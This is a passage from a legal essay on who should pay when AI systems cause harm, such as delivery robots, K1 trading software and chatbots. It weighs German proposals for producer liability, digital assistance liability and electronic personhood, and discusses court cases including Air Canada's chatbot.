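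Courts would also have to decide which injuries the software caused. If a mower's camera is dirty and the model fails to detect a foot, the cause could be the model or poor cleaning. A victim who no longer had to prove a defect might instead have to prove that the software was responsible, which is difficult with an opaque system. The 2019 expert group's proposal on record-keeping would help. Producers would have to build in logging where it was feasible and proportionate, and if records were missing, the court would presume the facts that those records should have helped the victim prove.

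### Why the car's keeper would still pay

Wagner would nevertheless keep the strict liability of car keepers. The victim needs only the number plate to find the keeper's insurer. The insurer would pay the victim, then recover the money from the producer if the digital danger had caused the accident.

An insurer is also better placed than a victim to find a pattern. If it covers 100,000 cars with the same driving model, it may notice that 30 of them have hit cyclists while turning right, whereas each injured cyclist knows of only their own accident.

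But the insurer can recover only if it has a claim against the producer, and under product liability that claim requires a defect. Suppose insurers pay €10 million a year for accidents caused by one driving model, and can prove a defect in cases worth €4 million. The producer has no financial reason to spend €5 million a year on an improvement that would prevent all these accidents. If the producer were strictly liable for the digital danger, it would owe the full €10 million and make the improvement. Wagner's arrangement for cars therefore works much better if the legislature also adopts his rule for producers.

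Recovering the money adds costs because two companies have to process the same claim. German social insurers and liability insurers often save such costs by agreeing in advance what share each will pay. Motor insurers and carmakers could do the same, although a carmaker would gain little from improving its model unless the shares changed with accident rates.

It is less clear why the arrangement should stop at cars. A number plate and a local insurer would also help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, particularly if the developer were abroad or insolvent. Wagner can rely on the existing registration and insurance system for cars, whereas robots would need a new one. That might be worth the expense for machines on public pavements, but probably not for a mower in a private garden.

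### What operators still control

Wagner's argument about control is strongest for the decision that immediately causes the accident, but operators still choose where, when and how much to use a system. For example, a taxi company could keep its driverless cars off motorways even if another company supplied the driving software.

The choice of time can matter just as much. Suppose a robot trip causes €2 of expected harm at quiet times and €12 when children are leaving school. If one trip in ten takes place at school closing time, the average is €3. A strictly liable developer that cannot tell the trips apart would have to charge the courier company €3 for each. The company would then make a school-time trip worth €5 to it, which causes €12 of expected harm, and cancel a quiet trip worth €2.50, which would cause only €2. If the company were liable itself and knew the risks, it would get both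 decisions right.

A developer that receives location data from its robots could charge more for school-time trips, and might know the risks better than a small courier company. Producer liability could therefore influence operators through prices, just as Zech expects operator liability to influence developers. Which form of liability works better depends largely on who has the data and whether the contract allows the price to vary.

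Operators can also change the system itself. Under the new product liability rules, a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its producer, and Wagner's rule could likewise treat a company that retrains a model as its producer. It is harder to decide who should be liable when a robot keeps learning from its surroundings after delivery, because the developer chose the learning method and the operator chose the surroundings.

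The case for producer liability is weakest when the developer has no continuing access to the system. A courier company might download a freely available model, train it on its own street footage and install it in its robots. The developer could not monitor or update those robots, so if liability follows control, the courier company should pay.

The 2019 expert group's test, under which the party with more control over the risk is liable, can deal with all these arrangements. However, the pedestrian would need to know how two companies had divided the work before knowing whom to sue. To avoid this, Bertolini proposes a single responsible operator with a right to recover money from others in the supply chain. But he also suggests that the legislature could replace the operator with the AI Act's "provider" and "deployer", roughly the developer and the professional user, which would give the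 pedestrian two possible defendants. If each were liable for the full amount, the pedestrian could sue whichever was easier to reach, and the two companies could agree by contract who would bear the cost.

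## Treating AI as an assistant or as a legal person

The proposals so far treat the delivery robot as a source of danger and would hold whoever controls it liable. Private law also has rules for harm that results from another person's decisions, and some German scholars think these offer a better model for AI. The choice matters because the rules for pets, employees and contractual helpers can produce different results for the same injury.

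Pet owners are strictly liable under § 833 of the Civil Code because animals act unpredictably on instinct. A dog may bite even when nobody has given it a task. Gerhard Wagner argues that a system that chooses between options within its instructions is more like an employee than a pet. A courier company gives a delivery robot an address, as it would a human courier, and the robot works out how to get there.

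German law has two main rules on human helpers. Under § 278, anyone who uses a helper to perform a contract is liable to the other party for the helper's fault as if it were their own. If a window cleaner's employee carelessly drops a bucket on the customer's glass table, the window cleaner must pay for the damage and cannot avoid liability by showing that they chose the employee carefully.

§ 831 applies even without a contract. An employer must pay for harm that an employee unlawfully causes while doing the job, unless the employer proves that it selected and supervised the employee carefully, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. If the bucket hits a passer-by, the window cleaner therefore has a defence that was not available against the customer.

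Neither rule covers software directly. Even if a court applied § 831 by analogy, the injured pedestrian would gain little, because a courier company that had chosen and supervised its robot carefully would not be liable, just as a careful keeper of a working animal would not be.

### Digital assistance liability

Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt, wants to keep the analogy with human helpers but remove the employer's escape. He calls the result digital assistance liability (*Assistenzhaftung*). Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, set five conditions:

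1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully, and no programmer could have foreseen or explained this.
4. Its action amounts to a breach of a duty of care in contract or tort.
5. The action caused the harm.

The user then pays, however careful they were. In the pavement case, the company delegated a delivery to the robot, which chose its own path and swerved into a pedestrian, breaking the pedestrian's hip. Nobody foresaw the swerve or can explain it. A human courier who veered into a pedestrian for no reason would have breached a duty of care, so the company would owe the cost of treatment and the lost earnings, regardless of the robot's weight or speed.

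Read literally, the third condition might defeat the claim if an engineer later worked out why the robot had swerved, even though the company took the same risk by delegating the delivery. A legislature that adopted the proposal would do better to leave out explainability.

Digital assistance liability is narrower than hazard-based strict liability in that it requires a wrong by the system. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot, which swerves as a careful courier would and knocks over the pedestrian. The company would have to pay under a rule like § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, but not under Teubner's rule, because the robot did nothing wrong.

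Liability for AI as an assistant is wider than hazard-based strict liability in another respect, because it does not require a special physical danger and can cover purely financial loss, such as money lost through bad investment software. But which losses count depends on ordinary principles of contract and tort, and German tort law rarely compensates purely financial loss caused by carelessness. This advantage therefore mainly helps victims who have a contract with the user.

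### The K1 dispute

Beckers and Teubner illustrate their rule with a dispute about K1, an investment system that gauged investors' mood from online sources to predict the prices of US stock futures. The Austrian company 42.cx developed K1, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*. The London firm Tyndaris Investments offered it to the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan in 2017. On 14 February 2018, Li lost more than $20 million through a stop-loss order, which triggers a sale once the price reaches a set level.

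In Beckers and Teubner's analysis, the investment manager delegated its contractual duty to manage the portfolio to K1. It would therefore be liable for K1's breach of that duty, as it would be for a human portfolio manager's breach. They reject strict liability in this case because the investment manager would have to pay for every loss K1 caused, including losses from proper trades.

In the actual lawsuit, Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's investment company countersued for $23 million, claiming that Costa had exaggerated what the technology could do, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. Tyndaris's lawyers denied this and said that nobody had guaranteed Li a profit, Financial Advisor reported. Courts can resolve a claim about a false sales pitch under existing law without deciding whether a computer made a wrongful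 decision. The London court had scheduled the trial for April 2020, but no judgment on the merits appears to have been published.

Even if the court had considered K1's decision, the loss alone would not have shown that the decision was wrongful. People use stop-loss orders to limit losses, so a sale that loses $20 million may be prudent if the manager has good reason to fear losing $40 million. Beckers and Teubner call the order unlawful but do not explain what a competent manager would have done instead.

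### When does an algorithm act wrongly?

A court could compare the algorithm with a careful human or with other algorithms. Beckers and Teubner's *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), the revised German edition of their book, discusses the standard under the English label "reasonable algorithm". Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023) considers both comparisons when asking whether an autonomous product has a design defect.

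Suppose delivery robots injure ten people per million trips and careful human couriers injure twenty. In six of the robots' ten accidents, a careful human would have hit the pedestrian too. The other four result from strange mistakes, such as treating a shadow as a kerb. If the robots are held to the standard of a careful human, the company pays for those four, even though its robots are safer overall.

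If the court compares the robot with others on the market, and all of them make the same mistake about shadows, the company may owe the pedestrian nothing, as can happen when a product is as safe as any available design. If the court instead compares every robot with the best one, companies using other models must pay whenever the best model would have avoided the accident.

The human standard is easier to apply on a pavement, because judges know how a careful pedestrian or courier behaves. They can also assess what the robot did without understanding how it processes information, so opacity causes fewer problems. But the human standard will become too lenient if robots learn to avoid accidents that no human could avoid. It is also of little use for judging a system like K1, which works in a way no human manager could.

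### Stricter liability for machines than for employees

Wagner objects that Teubner's rule would make a company more strictly liable for a machine than for an employee. If a careless human courier knocks over a pedestrian, the company can avoid liability under § 831 by proving that it selected and supervised the courier carefully. Under Teubner's rule, it could not avoid liability if a robot did the same. Wagner would remove the disparity by reforming § 831 so that employers are always liable for their employees' wrongs. The Federal Ministry of Justice drafted such a reform in 1967, but the legislature never enacted it.

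The disparity is smaller than it appears from § 831 alone. A careless courier is personally liable to the pedestrian. Under German employment law, an employee who was only slightly careless can require the employer to cover the claim, and the pedestrian can have a court seize that right. The employer may therefore end up paying even if it has a defence under § 831. A robot is not personally liable, so its user has no such claim to cover.

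Mayrhofer proposes a reform that would build on human helpers' personal liability. The employer would be liable for the helper's debt much as a guarantor is, and the victim could claim from the employer directly. This could make employers pay for human mistakes even where § 831 would let them escape liability, but a legislature would have to word the rule differently for robots because they have no liability of their own for an employer to guarantee.

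Teubner also argues from equal treatment that a firm should not escape liability by replacing a human helper with software. This is a good argument in contract law. Under § 278, an investment firm cannot escape liability for a human manager's mistakes, so it should not be able to escape liability by using K1. Outside contract, however, equal treatment would only extend § 831 to software, including the employer's defence. It would justify strict liability for the pavement robot only if the legislature first adopted Wagner's reform.

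The legal theorist Marietta Auer (2019) rejects the starting point in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*. She points out that most accidents probably involve no breach of duty and that the law deliberately leaves many victims to bear their own losses. An uncompensated loss caused by software is not enough to show that anyone should pay for it. She expects courts to develop stricter, more objective duties for people who program and use such systems.

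Auer also argues that liability for helpers makes little sense for software, because the threat of having to reimburse the user cannot motivate a program. But Teubner's rule makes the user pay, so it can still lead the user to buy a safer system or delegate less.

### Why the user pays

Digital assistance liability falls only on the user. Other scholars object that this puts all the risk on someone who may have no influence over the algorithm, and they would make the producer liable too. Beckers and Teubner reply that each party should bear the risk it has assumed. They argue that the user should bear the risk of delegation because the user decides to delegate a task and benefits from the division of labour. The producer would continue to bear the risks of programming, manufacture and monitoring under product liability.

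This reply justifies making the courier company pay for its decision to send a robot instead of a person. It is less convincing about the swerve, which may result from a weakness in the developer's model. It is hard to separate the risk of delegating to a bad model from the risk of having built one. Beckers and Teubner criticise general strict liability because the operator does not always create the risk, but many users who would be liable under their own rule do not create it either.

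A pensioner who delegates the gardening to a robot mower has fewer options than the courier company, which could raise its prices or negotiate with the developer. The five conditions make no exception for private users, so the pensioner would be liable for the mower's wrongful decisions and would need insurance that covered them. Wagner's producer liability would protect the pensioner better, and Zech would exempt operators without specialist knowledge.

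### Human-machine teams and interconnected systems

Digital assistance liability works only if the victim can attribute the wrongful decision to a particular algorithm. Beckers and Teubner propose two further regimes for cases where the victim cannot do this.

Beckers and Teubner illustrate a human-machine association with a partly fictional version of the Panama Papers investigation. Journalists use software to sort a huge collection of documents, review its results carefully and still falsely accuse a company of misconduct. The mistake results from the combined work, and nobody can tell whether the people or the software caused it. Beckers and Teubner would treat the association as having acted and make its members liable, including the software's producer.

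The victim would normally sue the producer, or a news organisation if one controlled the network. The defendant could then recover money from the other members according to how much they controlled and benefited from the work. If the damages were €100,000 and the producer's share was 60 per cent, the producer would recover €40,000 from the other members. In a 2023 review of the book, García-Micó compares this with market-share liability, which American courts developed for victims of the drug diethylstilbestrol.

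The third regime covers harm caused by interacting algorithms. In the American flash crash of May 2010, a trader placed deceptive orders, but Beckers and Teubner attribute most of the damage to trading algorithms that reacted to one another. They propose that the users and producers of such algorithms finance an industry fund according to market share. Unlike Zech's accident insurance, the fund would pay only if the algorithms had together breached a legal duty, so ordinary market losses would not qualify. The regulator could also order firms to slow their algorithms.

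Together the three regimes cover more cases than a rule for dangerous machines, but the victim has to know which one applies. Suppose a remote supervisor adjusts the delivery robot's course just before it swerves. If the robot made the wrongful decision, the courier company pays. If the supervisor's and the robot's parts in the decision can't be separated, the developer will usually be the main defendant. The more opaque the system, the harder it is to tell these cases apart.

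### Partial legal capacity

Teubner would give the algorithm partial legal capacity so that the law could treat it as an agent or helper. The algorithm could then make contracts that bind its user, and its mistakes could count as breaches of the user's duties. It would own nothing and would not owe damages itself. Beckers and Teubner think courts could grant this capacity, as they have to some human associations. For example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised in 2001 that a civil-law partnership can hold rights and sue in its own name.

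German courts can often attribute a computer's actions to its user without giving the computer legal status. In a 2012 case about an automated airline booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration produced by a computer comes from the person who uses the computer, and that the declaration's meaning depends on how the recipient could reasonably understand it. Attributing the contract to the user is less natural if an AI purchasing agent chooses the supplier, the goods and the price, and the user learns of the contract only afterwards.

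Partial capacity also does not solve the problem of an agent that exceeds its authority. If a human agent with authority to spend €10,000 orders goods for €50,000, and the principal refuses to approve the purchase, the agent can be personally liable to the supplier. An algorithm without assets cannot pay. Auer suggests programming the algorithm not to exceed its authority, which is sensible for a simple spending limit but less helpful for autonomy risk, because nobody can write a rule against every mistake they did not foresee.

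Auer argues more generally that responsibility does not require a new legal status. Product liability applies to a company whatever its legal form, and it does not make the production process a legal person. A legislature could likewise make users responsible for a learning system's errors as they are for a human helper's. That rule would achieve most of what Teubner wants without requiring courts to decide when an algorithm becomes capable of legal action.

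### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, for the long term, a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" who would themselves be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

*Persona Ex Machina* (Mejia, 2025) presents the liability-gap argument for legal personhood, which holds that the more independent a machine becomes, the less its actions can be attributed to its owner or user. But keepers of cars and pets are liable without anyone attributing a wrongful decision to them, so a legislature can close the gap without making the machine a person.

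A better argument for the electronic person is that it would give the victim one obvious defendant. Suppose one company supplies the delivery robot's body, another its steering model and a third its maps, while the courier company adds its own software. If the robot were a legal person with insurance, the pedestrian could claim against it, and the companies could argue about their shares later. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, so a robot would not need to be conscious to become one.

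Wagner (2019), in *Robot, Inc*, accepts that digital technology calls into question how the law divides responsibility between manufacturers and users. His main worry about electronic persons is that they have no assets unless somebody funds them. If a robot were liable instead of the companies behind it, it would shield them from liability as a thinly funded subsidiary shields its parent, and they would have less reason to prevent accidents.

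Making the robot an electronic person would add little. A legislature could require the companies to provide capital or insurance for the robot, but it could also impose that duty directly on the producer or the operator and give the pedestrian a claim against the insurer.

It would also be difficult to decide which entity should be the legal person. A thousand delivery robots may run copies of one model, and the developer may replace that model overnight. The law could recognise each robot, the model or the whole fleet as the person. If many systems contributed to an accident, the victim would have to work out which electronic person was responsible, as Beckers and Teubner point out.

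In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal, partly because they thought it would conflict with human rights. Auer likewise insists that human dignity belongs only to humans. This is a strong objection to giving robots human rights but a weaker one to a status that only lets people sue them, since a limited company can owe damages without having human dignity.

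The Commission's expert group concluded in 2019 that legal personality for AI was unnecessary, and the Parliament abandoned the idea in its 2020 resolution. Some American states have gone further. Idaho excluded AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah barred its public bodies from granting it in 2024. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill with a similar aim.

Teubner's proposal has not become law either. The keeper of a self-driving car was already liable without fault in 2024, so Beckers and Teubner's book of that year goes too far in claiming that nobody is liable under current law if an autonomous algorithm causes harm and the people involved did nothing wrong. The German Product Liability Act of 2026 further narrows this gap in liability by treating software as a product, but it does not make users liable for an algorithm as they would be for a helper.

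Courts have shown little interest in treating AI as separate from the company that runs it. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer about refunds for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

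In September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg prohibited xAI from spreading a false claim that its chatbot Grok had made about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court attributed the statement to xAI. But a German injunction does not require fault, so the decision does not settle whether a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would also owe damages.
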